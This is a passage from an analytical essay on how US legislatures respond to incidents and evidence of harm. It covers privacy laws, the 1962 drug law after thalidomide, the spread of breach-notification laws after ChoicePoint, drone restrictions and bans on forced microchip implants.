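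It is doubtful that the law would have saved Schaeffer, because it still lets licensed private investigators obtain the records for approved purposes, and Bardo got her address through one. Press groups also argued that a stalker could find most addresses in property records, voter rolls or the telephone directory. The directory would not have helped Bardo, as Gregory Nojeim of the ACLU pointed out, because Schaeffer had paid to keep her number unlisted.

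### Exposure without proof of misuse

On 5 April 2002 someone broke into a California database that held the names, Social Security numbers and payroll deductions of about 265,000 state employees. Officials discovered the intrusion on 7 May but did not tell the employees until 24 May, according to press reports collected by the Information Security News mailing list. The potential victims included the governor, Gray Davis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hackers Break Into State Personnel Computers*, and state legislators, according to the employment law firm Littler.

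Davis signed SB 1386 on 25 September. It requires state agencies and businesses to notify Californians when an intruder may have obtained their unencrypted personal data. Senator Steve Peace had introduced the bill in February, before the break-in, but legislators amended it repeatedly that year, and the employees' complaints gave them a reason to finish it.

Nobody had shown that the intruder used or even copied the data. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse reported in *Identity Theft Precautions for California State Employees* (2002) that officials were fairly sure nothing had left the system. The break-in was therefore weak evidence of identity theft, but much better evidence of the problem the law addressed, which was failure to notify people of breaches. Officials had known about the break-in for 17 days before they told the people at risk.

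The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) relied on a local statistic to show the wider danger of identity theft. Its findings cite 1,932 identity theft cases reported to the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department in 2000, more than twice the previous year's number. The figure shows that identity theft was growing, but it doesn't measure how much of it began with stolen databases.

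The Investment Company Institute (2002), which represents mutual funds, told Peace that the bill would neither reduce nor prevent identity theft. Neither side could test the claim because no state had such a law. In 2011, after most states had copied California, the economists Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated that the laws had cut identity theft from breaches by about 6 per cent, a small effect but more than the institute had predicted.

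Illinois acted on even less evidence of injury. Pay By Touch, a California company, let customers of Jewel-Osco supermarkets and other shops pay with a fingerprint. It went bankrupt in late 2007, and its customers did not know who would end up with their fingerprints. Representative Kathy Ryg raised the case in the House debate in May 2008, saying that thousands of people were wondering what would become of their data. Their worry was reasonable, since a bankruptcy court can sell a company's database along with its other assets.

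The Biometric Information Privacy Act passed that year. It requires companies to obtain written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans, and forbids them to sell the data. In the act's findings, the legislature argued that people can replace a stolen Social Security number but not a stolen fingerprint. It also wrote that the full ramifications of the technology "are not fully known", and treated that as a reason to act. The bankruptcy had made a hypothetical risk easier to picture, because a company could fail while holding data that identifies people for life.

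In Maryland the harm was certain but small. In late 2010, the state corrections department asked Robert Collins, a prison officer returning from leave, for his Facebook password at a mandatory interview. The interviewer logged in and read his account. The department said it was looking for links to gangs. The ACLU took up his complaint, and in 2012 Maryland became the first state to bar employers from demanding such passwords. Reporters had found a few similar cases in other states, but nobody knew how many employers asked for passwords.

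Collins's case at least proved that a Maryland employer had done it, and the employer was the state itself. California's legislature was also regulating something that had gone wrong inside its own government. That removes a common defence. A company can dispute what happened on its premises or blame a rogue employee, but a state agency has to answer to the legislators who are asking.

### Laws the size of the incident

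Drafters responding to a single case are also tempted to regulate only the kind of record it involved. The video law covers anyone who rents, sells or delivers "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials". The Senate Judiciary Committee gave laser discs and open-reel films as examples of similar materials. It also said that a department store would have to protect records of the videos it sold, but not of its other products. The law left out records of magazine subscriptions and book purchases, which could be just as revealing.

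Members of Congress knew that the privacy problem extended beyond video rentals. At the hearing, Leahy described a future in which people would pay bills and buy food through their telephones and televisions, so that a company could tell when he left the house and what he liked to eat. His bill barely addressed such records. In 1998 Kenneth Starr, the prosecutor investigating President Clinton, subpoenaed a Washington bookshop for records of Monica Lewinsky's purchases. No federal statute gave book buyers the same protection as people who rented films, although even the video law allows grand jury subpoenas, with some safeguards.

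The law's wording also suited later technology poorly. In 2012 a federal court in California held that the law could cover Hulu, a streaming service with no tapes or shops. The original text required customers to consent in writing each time a company sought to disclose their records, which made it awkward for Netflix to let people share what they were watching on Facebook. Congress amended the law in January 2013 to allow consent online, for up to two years at a time. Since then, customers have sued many websites that show videos and pass viewing data to advertisers. Each successful plaintiff is entitled to at least $2,500, so a site that shows news clips may face large claims. The law does not cover sites that publish only text, even if they share their readers' habits.

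Maryland's law had a smaller gap of the same kind. After Collins complained, the corrections department stopped asking for passwords and invited applicants to log in while the interviewer watched. The new law banned demands for a password or other means of access but did not mention this practice, although several states' later laws did.

A single incident can lead to a broad law, as the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch did in Illinois. The drafters defined the law's subject by the type of data rather than limiting it to shops that take payment by fingerprint. The law has since been applied to employers who use fingerprints to record working hours, and to Facebook, which paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit over software that recognised faces in photographs. Businesses complain that nobody in 2008 intended this, and they may be right. A broad law based on one bankruptcy can impose costs that legislators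 never examined, but the Illinois law did not become obsolete when Pay By Touch disappeared.

A narrow privacy bill may be easier to pass. Senator Charles Grassley told the Senate that the video bill gave meaning to privacy "in a narrow area" (*Personal Privacy with Respect to Videotapes, Audiovisual Materials, and Library Materials*, Congressional Record, 1988). The bill had earlier covered libraries too, and that version might have stalled over the FBI's objections. But Congress rarely returns to broaden a narrow law. The outrage that had united the committee faded once Congress had protected video rental records like Bork's.

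### Incidents that produced no law

All five of these incidents led to laws, so they cannot show how often an incident leads to one. Estimating that requires looking at incidents that did not lead to laws, some of which closely resemble the famous ones.

In 1999 a stalker killed Amy Boyer outside her workplace in New Hampshire. He had bought the workplace address from an online information broker, much as Bardo had bought Schaeffer's address. Members of Congress proposed a law in Boyer's name that would have restricted the sale of Social Security numbers, but privacy groups attacked its exceptions for business, and it never took effect. In 2021 a Catholic newsletter used commercially available location data to link a senior American priest, Jeffrey Burrill, to a gay dating app, and he resigned. The newsletter exposed more about Burrill than the Bork profile had about Bork, yet Congress passed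 no general limit on the sale of such data in response.

Legislators may not pass a law even when they are victims themselves. In March 2023, hackers stole data on more than 56,000 customers of Washington, D.C.'s health insurance exchange, including members of Congress and their staff. The House held a hearing, but that Congress did not pass a general breach-notification law. Every state already had one, which made a federal law less urgent, and the parties had argued for years about whether a federal law should override the state laws.

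Political scientists call such incidents focusing events. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at the same time. The definition includes near misses. It fits privacy incidents imperfectly. California officials, for example, knew about the payroll intrusion more than two weeks before the public did, and the scandal was about that delay.

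Birkland avoided the selection problem by starting from events rather than laws. He gathered records of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, including those that changed nothing, and examined how Congress discussed each subject afterwards. Damage alone did not explain the response. Earthquakes led to more policy debate than hurricanes did because scientists and engineers had organised around earthquakes and had proposals ready, while hurricanes had no comparable group. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a deadlock over legislation that Congress had been considering for more than a decade.

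Privacy laws seem to follow a similar pattern, though five cases are limited evidence. Drafters of the video law could borrow from the privacy rules Congress had written for cable television in 1984. Boxer had her coalition, Peace had a bill in progress, and Collins had the ACLU's support. Amy Boyer's family also had a bill, but the groups that might have fought for it thought it was too weak. A campaigner with a sympathetic local victim but no draft that allies will support is in roughly the same position as someone who wanted to restrict motor vehicle records in the summer of 1989.

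## Harms that happened in other places

Each of the five privacy laws followed an incident inside the legislature's own territory, but lawmakers have also acted on harm that happened mostly elsewhere. In the best-known American example, Congress passed a drug law in 1962 after thalidomide, which no American pharmacy sold, had injured thousands of babies abroad.

### A drug that never reached American pharmacies

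The West German company Chemie Grünenthal developed the sedative thalidomide in the 1950s. Doctors in dozens of countries recommended it for morning sickness. In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked it to babies born with shortened or missing limbs, and by the following March many countries had banned it. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the number of affected births worldwide at more than 10,000.

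The American company Richardson-Merrell licensed thalidomide and applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval in September 1960, as WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) recounts. Kelsey, the FDA pharmacologist who handled the application, kept asking for better evidence of safety and never approved it. In August 1962, Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster* reported about half a dozen American cases, all involving tablets from abroad. The official count later rose to 17, including children whose mothers had taken the company's samples, and was probably too low.

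Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over its prices, and had already introduced a bill, S. 1552, in April 1961. According to Tantibanchachai, he thought the bill was losing momentum by the summer of 1962, so he alerted the press to thalidomide. On 15 July the *Washington Post* ran a front-page story about Kelsey, which Capital & Main treats as the turning point.

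The Senate Judiciary Committee approved a weakened version of the bill four days later, then reopened it. Its chairman, James Eastland, told the Senate on 23 August that the committee had reopened the bill because of the "tragic thalidomide episode" (Congressional Record (1962)). In the meantime, President Kennedy had sent amendments to strengthen the bill in his *Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Kennedy (1962)). Both chambers passed the bill unanimously, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

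The historian Richard McFadyen thought there would probably have been no law without thalidomide. He wrote this in his introduction to the National Library of Medicine's *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974), an interview with the government lawyer who drafted the administration's drug bills. He may have slightly overstated thalidomide's role, since the committee had approved a bill before it began reviewing the disaster. But the disaster clearly strengthened the bill and removed the opposition to it.

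### Why the foreign evidence transferred

Richardson-Merrell wanted to sell thalidomide, the same compound that Grünenthal sold, for some of the same purposes, and nobody had a reason to think that it would affect American embryos differently. Senators therefore did not need to argue by analogy, and the only open question was whether the drug could have reached pregnant women in the United States.

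The United States narrowly avoided widespread harm from thalidomide, though there were a few local incidents. Under the law then in force, a new drug was cleared automatically unless the FDA acted within 60 days, which it could extend to 180. Senator Kefauver told the Senate that some harmful drugs had reached the market because officials ran out of time. The company seeking approval for thalidomide had also given out more than 2.5 million tablets through some 1,200 doctors, in what it called clinical trials. About 20,000 patients took them, at least 207 of whom were pregnant. Kefauver called the episode a "near calamity".

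The bill already addressed some of these failures. It required the FDA to approve a drug before anyone could sell it, let officials demand records from trials, and allowed the government to suspend a dangerous drug immediately. To explain the suspension power, Kefauver asked senators to suppose that thalidomide had gone on sale and thousands of deformed children were being born.

The Senate also had evidence of harm at home. The committee's July report listed drugs that the FDA had cleared but manufacturers later had to withdraw, some of which had caused cataracts, blood disorders, kidney disease or death. Kefauver described these side effects as serious but less dramatic than thalidomide's. Evidence of injuries to Americans had therefore done less to advance the bill than a foreign disaster with a single visible cause, which is hard to explain if legislators simply give local harm more weight.

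The thalidomide disaster helped some parts of the bill more than others. Kefauver had wanted to force companies to license expensive patented drugs to competitors, and the disaster was no evidence for that. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy, notes that Congress left out most of his measures on prices. Yet the law's most important change, a requirement to prove that a drug works, also had little to do with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. Kefauver supported this requirement by arguing that makers of hog medicines had been under the same duty since 1913.

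Critics still dispute whether the remedy fitted the harm. Kefauver wanted to let the FDA require animal tests before human trials, and said that tests on rabbits would have revealed the danger. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, a critique of animal testing, objects that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals. It calls the law a product of "regulatory panic". Even if Kefauver was right about rabbits, the objection matters, because a general duty to test on animals would not have ensured that companies chose rabbits.

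### Thirty-five thousand letters to Californians

ChoicePoint, a company based in Georgia, sold personal information to landlords, employers and police forces. In 2005 it became the main exhibit for laws that require companies to tell people about data breaches. California was then the only state with such a law, the one its legislature had passed after the break-in at the state payroll. The sequence was as follows:

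1. Identity thieves set up about 50 fictitious businesses and used them to buy access to ChoicePoint's files. The company learned of the fraud by October 2004, according to InformationWeek's *Law Requires ChoicePoint to Disclose Fraud*.
2. ChoicePoint told the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department. The company later said that an investigator had asked it to wait until January before warning anyone.
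3. In early 2005 it wrote to about 35,000 Californians, as California law required.
4. The letters became news. Attorneys general from 19 states demanded the same warning for their own residents, and ChoicePoint sent about 110,000 more letters.

Claims Journal's *ChoicePoint Notifies 144,778 of Theft; Nigerian Perpetrator Sentenced to 16 Months* (2005) reports that ChoicePoint explained the delay between the two mailings by saying investigators had only later found that people outside California might be affected. ACLU's *The ChoicePoint ID Theft Case* casts doubt on that explanation, because the company promised to notify other states only after the Californian letters became public. It also cites a securities filing in which ChoicePoint said it had counted only records that the thieves opened after 1 July 2003, the day California's law took effect. Even the national figure of 145,000 therefore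 depended on one state's statute, and the true number may have been higher.

About three-quarters of the people on ChoicePoint's list lived outside California. A legislator in Ohio could have regarded the breach as a Californian problem until the second mailing, when some of the legislator's own constituents received letters about it. California's law had made the breach a local incident in state after state by producing information that the other states had no means of getting themselves. Joanne McNabb, who ran California's privacy office, said that without the law ChoicePoint "wouldn't necessarily have been telling anybody."

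Within days, a Georgia legislator proposed a bill modelled on California's. By early April, 26 states were considering notification bills, many at the urging of their attorneys general (Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005)). By 2018 every state had a notification law. Nearly all the states used California's as a template, according to *Data Privacy and Breach Reporting*, a legal survey, although their laws differ on whether a company must notify people of a breach that poses no reasonable threat of harm.

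Soon after the ChoicePoint breach became public, Bank of America disclosed that it had lost backup tapes containing private data, and this also prompted states to act. The Federal Trade Commission found at least 800 victims of identity theft from the ChoicePoint breach, only about one for every 180 people notified (InternetNews' *ChoicePoint Settles With 44 States in Data Losses*). States acted mainly because companies were keeping breaches secret. ChoicePoint was excellent evidence of this because it had treated people differently depending on their state.

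The states that copied the law in 2005 knew that it made companies disclose breaches, but they could not know whether it reduced identity theft, because it had been in force for less than two years.

### A scandal and a ballot measure

In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users, a count that eventually reached 87 million worldwide. On 28 June California enacted the Consumer Privacy Act, which lets people find out what a business knows about them, have it deleted and forbid its sale. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 375* (2018) cites the scandal in its findings and adds that hearings in Congress had shown how vulnerable personal information was. The findings don't give the number of Californians affected, even though Facebook is based in the state.

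A ballot initiative caused the law's last-minute timing, although the findings, read alone, suggest that an international scandal led to the state law in little over three months. Privacy campaigners had sent the initiative's text to the state's attorney general on 17 November 2017 (Clarip's *Proposed California Consumer Privacy Rights Act Text*), four months before the scandal. They collected 625,000 signatures, nearly twice the number they needed. Technology and telephone companies were reportedly ready to spend $100 million against the measure, according to IVN's *California Legislature Passes Most Sweeping Privacy Protection in Country* (2018).

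The campaigners offered to withdraw the initiative if the legislature passed an acceptable law before the deadline for the November ballot. Businesses had a strong reason to accept, because California's legislature can rewrite its own laws every year but generally can't amend a law passed by voters unless the measure itself allows it. AB 375 had begun in 2017 as a bill about internet providers and stalled. Its new text passed the Senate 36–0 and the Assembly 69–0, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it the same day, one day before the deadline. The bill specified that it would take effect only if the initiative was withdrawn.

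The unanimous vote is therefore poor evidence that every member found the scandal persuasive. Some probably disliked the law but voted for it to avoid one they liked even less. The ACLU of Northern California thought public concern was at a record high after Cambridge Analytica, but complained that the legislature had drafted the law hastily and that the law failed to protect privacy.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal probably made the initiative more likely to win. The news broke while campaigners were still collecting signatures, and Facebook stopped funding the opposition in April, the week its chief executive testified to Congress. Rusch, who directed the consumer group CALPIRG, gave equal credit to the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit bureau. The Equifax breach is a better match for the part of the law that lets people sue over breaches. A right to forbid sales of personal data might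 not have stopped Cambridge Analytica, whose data came from a quiz app that used access Facebook gave to outside developers.

Congress held the hearings that California cited but passed no general privacy law, and no other state enacted a comparably broad one until Virginia did in 2021. If the scandal had been enough to produce a law, at least a few other legislatures should have acted in 2018, since they had the same news. Only California faced the ballot measure, so the measure explains the vote and its date much better, while the scandal helps to explain why the threat of a ballot measure was credible.

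### What predicts whether states copy each other

Three cases can't show how often evidence from one place changes the law in another. Political scientists have studied this question, which they call policy diffusion, by looking for patterns in when states adopted many different laws.

*Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025), the largest recent study, covers 602 policies that the 48 contiguous states adopted between the 1950s and 2020. For each state without a given law, it tests whether more of the most similar third of other states had adopted the law than chance would predict. It measures similarity separately by distance, by population and economy, by voting, and by the party in control of the state government. The resulting score runs from −1 to +1. If 16 states have a law and 5 of them are among a state's 15 nearest, the score for distance is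 about zero. If 10 of them are, it is nearly 1.

A statistical model then estimated how well each score predicts adoption in the following period. The last column below uses the coefficients for the 2010s to show how much a state's odds of adoption increase when the score rises from 0 to 1.

| Similarity to earlier adopters | Earlier coefficient | 2010s coefficient | Increase in odds, 2010s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
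| Distance | 0.36 (1970s) | 0.42 | 52% |
| Population and economy | 0.23 (1980s) | 0.20 | 22% |
| Republican share of the vote | 0.10 (1970s) | 0.48 | 62% |
| Same party controls the government | Inconsistent | 0.64 | 90% |

The figure for party control applies to states where one party holds the governorship and both chambers. In such a state, a law with a 5 per cent chance of adoption in a given year would have about a 9 per cent chance once states under the same party had clearly taken it up. Public opinion does not seem to account for this. When DellaVigna and Kim added surveys of voters' policy views and data on migration between states, the coefficient for party control in recent decades fell only from 0.58 to 0.55.

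Most of these results are correlations, so neighbouring states may be copying each other or may simply share a problem or a lobbyist. One part of the study comes closer to showing cause. Since 1990, states have been about 2 percentage points more likely to adopt a policy that fits a party's leaning once that party takes full control of the state. The study found no such effect between 1950 and 1989.

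The study gives less reason to hope that states copy policies that work. It took 53 policies that economists had evaluated, excluded three whose results were hard to classify, and divided the rest into those with good results and those with poor or mixed results. Partisanship had become a significant predictor of adoption for both groups. The study also found that the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, spread mainly among Democratic states, although a larger share of people in Republican states stood to benefit.

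Narrower studies do find that governments learn from one another. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) gives the example of officials who wanted to insure poor children and looked for the states that had done so most cheaply. By contrast, it says, states adopted lotteries partly because their residents were crossing the border to buy tickets. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, by Charles Shipan and Craig Volden, examined smoking restrictions in 675 American cities. It found that larger cities were better at learning from others and less likely to imitate them, and that the effect of imitation faded sooner than the effect of learning. A small legislature with few staff may likewise copy a respected state's law without examining the evidence behind it.

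DellaVigna and Kim had the dates of laws but not their texts, so they leave open how much of the partisan pattern comes from organisations that supply model bills, such as the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council. In 2019 *USA Today* and two partners compared nearly a million state bills with known model bills and found at least 10,000 that were almost entirely copied, of which more than 2,100 became law. Copying does not prove that legislators ignored the evidence. The breach laws were also copied, and the ChoicePoint breach had given each state a reason to want one. Experiments that show legislators different evidence about the same policy can separate these explanations better than adoption dates can.

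### Objections to distant cases

The drug and privacy laws passed unanimously, and legislators who vote for a bill seldom explain on the record why its evidence was weak. The cases still show which objections an opponent could have raised and how good the answers were.

Legislators can discount harm that happened elsewhere by saying that the other place had a different law. This was a serious objection in 1962, because Kennedy said that the United States had the best food and drug law in the world, and Kelsey had used it to keep thalidomide off the market. Supporters of a stricter law could answer because they knew exactly how the existing one might have failed. Approval was automatic if the FDA missed its deadline, and nobody had supervised the trials. Without such details, a disaster under weaker foreign rules could just as well be evidence that the domestic rules work.

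Legislators may also object that the people harmed elsewhere are different from their own constituents. This objection was weak against thalidomide, which acts on embryos in the same way everywhere, and it no longer applied to ChoicePoint once the company's second mailing identified victims in each state. It is stronger when the harm depends on how people behave. For example, teenagers in Australia, which has set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, may use their phones differently from teenagers in Nebraska. Courts let a city rely on another city's studies if it reasonably believes they are relevant, but a sceptical legislator can ask for more evidence.

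Finally, a legislator can argue that the other jurisdiction has already dealt with the problem. California's law led ChoicePoint to warn people in every state, but only after reporters noticed the letters to Californians and 19 attorneys general complained. A company with a less embarrassing breach could have warned only Californians. The argument is stronger when a company has to change the product itself for a large state and finds it cheaper to sell the same version everywhere. A second law may then add little, however strong the evidence of harm.

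## Drone laws passed before many harms were recorded

Legislatures sometimes regulate a technology before many harms from it have been recorded anywhere. In 2013, Florida, Virginia and Texas all restricted drones, which can carry cameras, although few Americans had seen one outside the news. Federal rules still barred most commercial drone flights, but Congress had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to open the national airspace to drones by September 2015, so legislators could expect many more of them within about two years.

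### Police drones that had never flown a mission

Florida's SB 92 barred police from gathering evidence with drones unless they had a warrant, faced an emergency such as imminent danger to life, or had a federal warning of a terrorist attack. Florida Senate staff found few police drones in the state. According to the Senate's *Searches and Seizures* (2013), Polk County officials tried one for a year but gave it up in 2010 because federal rules made it too expensive. Miami-Dade's police department owned two but had not used either in an actual operation by January 2013.

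The analysis cites no case of police wrongly watching a Floridian with a drone. Staff wrote about military equipment instead, including an army camera that could track objects on the ground from 65 miles away. The only disputed police use they mentioned, in a footnote, was in North Dakota, where the Border Patrol had offered its drone to officers who wanted to know whether three men were still armed during a cattle-rustling investigation. Many readers would consider that use sensible. In WUFT's *'Fine to kill terrorists'* (2013), the bill's sponsor, Senator Joe Negron, accepted drones as weapons against terrorists but wanted them kept away from Floridians.

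Staff had a better argument from case law. The U.S. Supreme Court had twice held that police did not conduct a search when they looked down on a home from an aircraft, once from 400 feet and once from 1,000. It had never ruled on drones, so Floridians could not be sure the Constitution barred police from watching homes the same way with drones, which cost far less.

Negron's original text allowed drones only after a terrorism warning. Committees added the exceptions for warrants and emergencies after police chiefs listed uses such as hostage-takings and woodland searches. Three committees then approved the companion bill with no votes against (Florida House of Representatives, *Searches and Seizures*, 2013). The floor votes were 117–0 and 39–0 (Wolverton, *Florida Legislature Passes Flawed but Forceful Anti-drone Bill*, 2013). Senator Rand Paul had introduced almost the same bill in Congress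 the year before, but it never left committee.

Virginia's legislators also proposed a warrant rule at first, then decided they needed time to study the subject, according to The Washington Post's *Both Chambers of VA General Assembly Approve 2-Year Moratorium on Use of Drones*. They barred police and regulatory agencies from using drones until July 2015, with exceptions for emergencies such as searches for missing children. Civil liberties groups, Tea Party activists and farm groups supported the pause, while several police organisations opposed it. Senator Donald McEachin, a sponsor, said that the country's founders "had no conception of things that would fly over them at night", and another supporter, quoted by the radio station WVTF, invoked George Orwell. The final votes were 93–4 and 40–0, according to LegiScan's *VA HB2012* (2013).

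Since a moratorium expires, legislators can more easily vote for one when they have little evidence of harm. But it is a poor way to learn whether their fears are justified, because it leaves no police drone flights to study, whether abusive or harmless. When Virginia's moratorium expired in 2015, legislators replaced it with a warrant requirement much like the one they had started with.

### Private cameras in Texas

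Texas aimed its HB 912 mainly at private users. The law made it a misdemeanour to photograph a person or private land from a drone with the intent to conduct surveillance, and let the people photographed sue. The Texas Legislature's *C.S.H.B. 912*, the House committee's report on the bill, bases its case on one forecast, the FAA's expectation that more than 30,000 unmanned vehicles and aircraft would be in American airspace by the end of the decade. That forecast is evidence of how exposed people would be to drones, but not of how many owners would use them to spy. The committee named no incident, and TCJL, a business lobby group that followed the hearing, noted that supporters mainly cited the potential for violations of privacy.

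The best-known drone story in Texas at the time supported the case against restrictions. In early 2012 reporters described how a hobbyist's aerial photographs had prompted an investigation of a Dallas meat-packing plant that seemed to be leaking blood into a creek. Critics of the restrictions suspected that some supporters wanted to protect businesses from this kind of scrutiny.

As introduced, Texas's HB 912 would have banned almost any drone image of private land taken without the owner's consent. The committee narrowed the ban to images taken for surveillance and exempted estate agents, university researchers and several kinds of police work. Each exemption satisfied people who might have opposed the bill. Journalists got no exemption and later sued. LegiScan's *TX HB912* (2013) lists 69 Republicans and 36 Democrats as sponsors, well over half of the legislature.

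### Governor Brown's vetoes

California's legislature passed two similar bills on evidence that was no better, and Governor Jerry Brown vetoed both.

| Bill | Whom it restricted | Misuse cited in the state | What supporters relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida SB 92 (2013) | Police | None | Military drones, one North Dakota case | Law |
| Virginia HB 2012 (2013) | Police and regulators | None reported | Fears of constant surveillance | Law |
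| Texas HB 912 (2013) | Mainly private users | None | Forecast of 30,000 drones | Law |
| California AB 1327 (2014) | Police and other public agencies | None | Forecast of 700 per cent market growth | Vetoed |
| California SB 142 (2015) | Private users | None | An opinion poll, a drone in Hawaii | Vetoed |

AB 1327 would have required police to get a warrant before using a drone, except in emergencies and a few other cases. The California Assembly's *AB 1327* (2014) says that no local police force appeared to be flying drones yet, though several had bought or considered them. Governor Brown vetoed the bill, objecting that its exceptions were too narrow and that it could require more than the federal and state constitutions did. He did not object that the harm was unproven. Herdt's *Calif. governor vetoes bill limiting drone surveillance* reported that the veto put him on the side of the bill's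 critics in law enforcement.

SB 142 would have made it trespass to fly a drone less than 350 feet above someone's property without permission. Its author, Senator Hannah-Beth Jackson, got the idea when a drone buzzed past her on holiday in Hawaii, according to Courthouse News' *CA Ban on Low Drones Over Homes Put to Gov*. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 142* (2015) cites a poll in which 73 per cent of respondents wanted drones regulated and 42 per cent opposed private ownership. The poll measured how worried people were, which matters politically but is little evidence of what drones had done.

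Trade associations opposing the bill said the industry was about to bring California 18,000 jobs and $14 billion. Amazon and Google also opposed it, according to Fortune (2015). Holland Michel (2015) pointed out in *The Life and Death of a Drone Bill* that hobbyists already had to stay below 400 feet, so the bill would have left them a 50-foot band of airspace over private land. Only four organisations had registered their support with the Senate, including the state's police chiefs, whose officers the bill exempted. Capital Public Radio (2015) reported that the bill was a couple of votes short for a while in the final Senate vote before it passed with 21, the minimum it needed.

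Brown objected mainly that a pilot would be liable "whether or not anyone's privacy was violated by the flight", and he asked for a more careful look at the subject. The next month he signed AB 856, which treats flying a drone over someone's land to record private activity as an invasion of privacy. The evidence of harm was no stronger than it had been four weeks earlier, but Brown accepted the same fear as a reason to legislate once the law applied only to people who did what Jackson feared.

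The drone bill with the strongest evidence that year also failed. During the 2015 wildfires, drones forced firefighters to ground or delay their aircraft several times. SB 168 would have made such interference a crime and protected emergency workers who damaged a drone from lawsuits. Brown vetoed it in a batch of nine bills, saying that each created a new crime, usually for conduct that was already illegal, according to the California Senate's *SB 271* (2015). SB 168's sponsor, Ted Gaines, told LAist that this reasoning was "dumb". In 2016 Brown signed a bill by Gaines that kept the protection from lawsuits but dropped the new crime. Slate's *California Governor Bravely Vetoes Bill to Ban Drones From Interfering With Firefighters* (2015) suggests that the size of California's drone industry may also have influenced him. That is plausible for SB 142 but less so for a ban on obstructing firefighters.

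### A flying gun in Connecticut

In July 2015 Austin Haughwout, an 18-year-old from Clinton, Connecticut, posted a video of a home-made drone firing a handgun in the woods. Millions of people watched it. Nobody was hurt, and local police could not find a state law that he had broken. In December he posted another video, in which a drone roasted a turkey with a flamethrower. The videos showed that an amateur could build an armed drone, although the risk of an attack with one was still hypothetical.

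Bills to ban armed drones followed in 2016 and 2017, but neither became law. The 2017 bill, which won a committee vote of 34–7, would have banned civilians from arming drones but let police do so under rules that a state training council would write. Connecticut would have become the first state to allow police drones with lethal weapons. Civil liberties groups objected to the police exemption. Legislators disagreed about whether anyone besides civilians should be allowed armed drones, not about whether the danger was real, since they had all been able to watch it.

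Wisconsin made it a felony in 2014 to operate an armed drone, more than a year before Haughwout's video appeared. In 2018, Congress banned armed drones nationwide unless the FAA authorises them.

### Whether the fears came true

Legislators were right that drones would multiply. By 2019, about 1.7 million small drones were in non-government use, according to FAA figures in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), a legal review by Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office. That is more than 50 times the number that worried the Texas committee.

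Recorded invasions of privacy did not grow nearly as fast. Writing for the Fifth Circuit in *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw*, Willett (2024) noted that by January 2024 the Texas state police had never arrested anyone under the 2013 law. One county had brought a single known prosecution, against someone who had secretly photographed a neighbour, which was the kind of harm the law's supporters had predicted. But one prosecution is weak evidence of how often this happens, because people may not notice a small, quiet aircraft, police may charge a voyeur under older laws, and the law itself may have deterred some people.

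At Congress's request, GAO's lawyers examined the laws that might already protect people's privacy from drones, from Peeping Tom statutes to California's rules on paparazzi. They also reported the views of federal agencies, companies and advocates, who still disagreed about whether drones raised any new privacy problem and whether existing law dealt with it. The review covers law and opinion, so it doesn't show how many people's privacy drones had violated.

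In one famous dispute, William Merideth of Hillview, Kentucky, shot down a drone in July 2015 that he said had hovered over his garden while his daughter was sunbathing. No one disputed the damage to the drone, but its owner, David Boggs, contested Merideth's account with flight data that he said showed it had stayed above 200 feet. A state judge dismissed the criminal charges against Merideth, and in 2017 a federal judge dismissed Boggs's lawsuit without deciding whether the flight had been a trespass.

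Police drones became common. Researchers at Bard College counted at least 1,578 state and local public safety agencies with drones in 2020. Some uses resembled what Florida's legislators had feared. For example, a Michigan township hired a drone operator to photograph a couple's land without a warrant during a zoning dispute. In 2024 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the township could use the photographs in a civil case of this kind even if the search was unconstitutional.

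The most disruptive civilian drone incident came in December 2018, when reports of drones closed London's Gatwick Airport for well over a day just before Christmas and disrupted the journeys of about 140,000 passengers. Police never identified a culprit, and nobody has published a verified photograph of the drone. The British government nevertheless widened the no-fly zone around airports from one kilometre to about five within three months. The state legislators of 2013 were right to expect trouble from drones, but their laws mostly addressed privacy, and they had given very little thought to airport closures.

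### Implants that nobody had forced on anyone

Bans on compulsory microchip implants are a clearer test of whether legislatures will act before harm is recorded, because their supporters had even less evidence of harm. In 2004 the FDA cleared a chip the size of a grain of rice that doctors could inject under a patient's skin to link the patient to medical records. Wisconsin banned forced implants in 2006, with penalties of up to $10,000 for each day of a violation. North Dakota and California followed in 2007, and other states passed similar laws later, including Nevada in 2019 and Indiana in 2020.

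Supporters had no documented case of an American employer forcing a chip on a worker. The nearest examples involved volunteers. Two employees of CityWatcher.com, a security company in Cincinnati, accepted implants in 2006, and about 50 people at a Wisconsin technology company did so in 2017. It is reasonable to worry that a worker might feel unable to refuse such an offer, but no one had reported that kind of pressure.

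Legislators could easily imagine the harm, since people already put chips in dogs and tags in cattle. Mark Cole, who proposed a similar ban in Virginia in 2010, mentioned a biblical prophecy that people would one day need a mark to buy or sell. Almost nobody opposed the bans, since even the chip's manufacturer said that implants should be voluntary. Forcing an implant on someone would normally have been battery even without the bans. The bans show that legislatures can require almost no evidence of harm when a law takes away nothing that anyone wants. They are weak evidence that legislators would do the same when prevention is expensive.

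### Why lawmakers acted early

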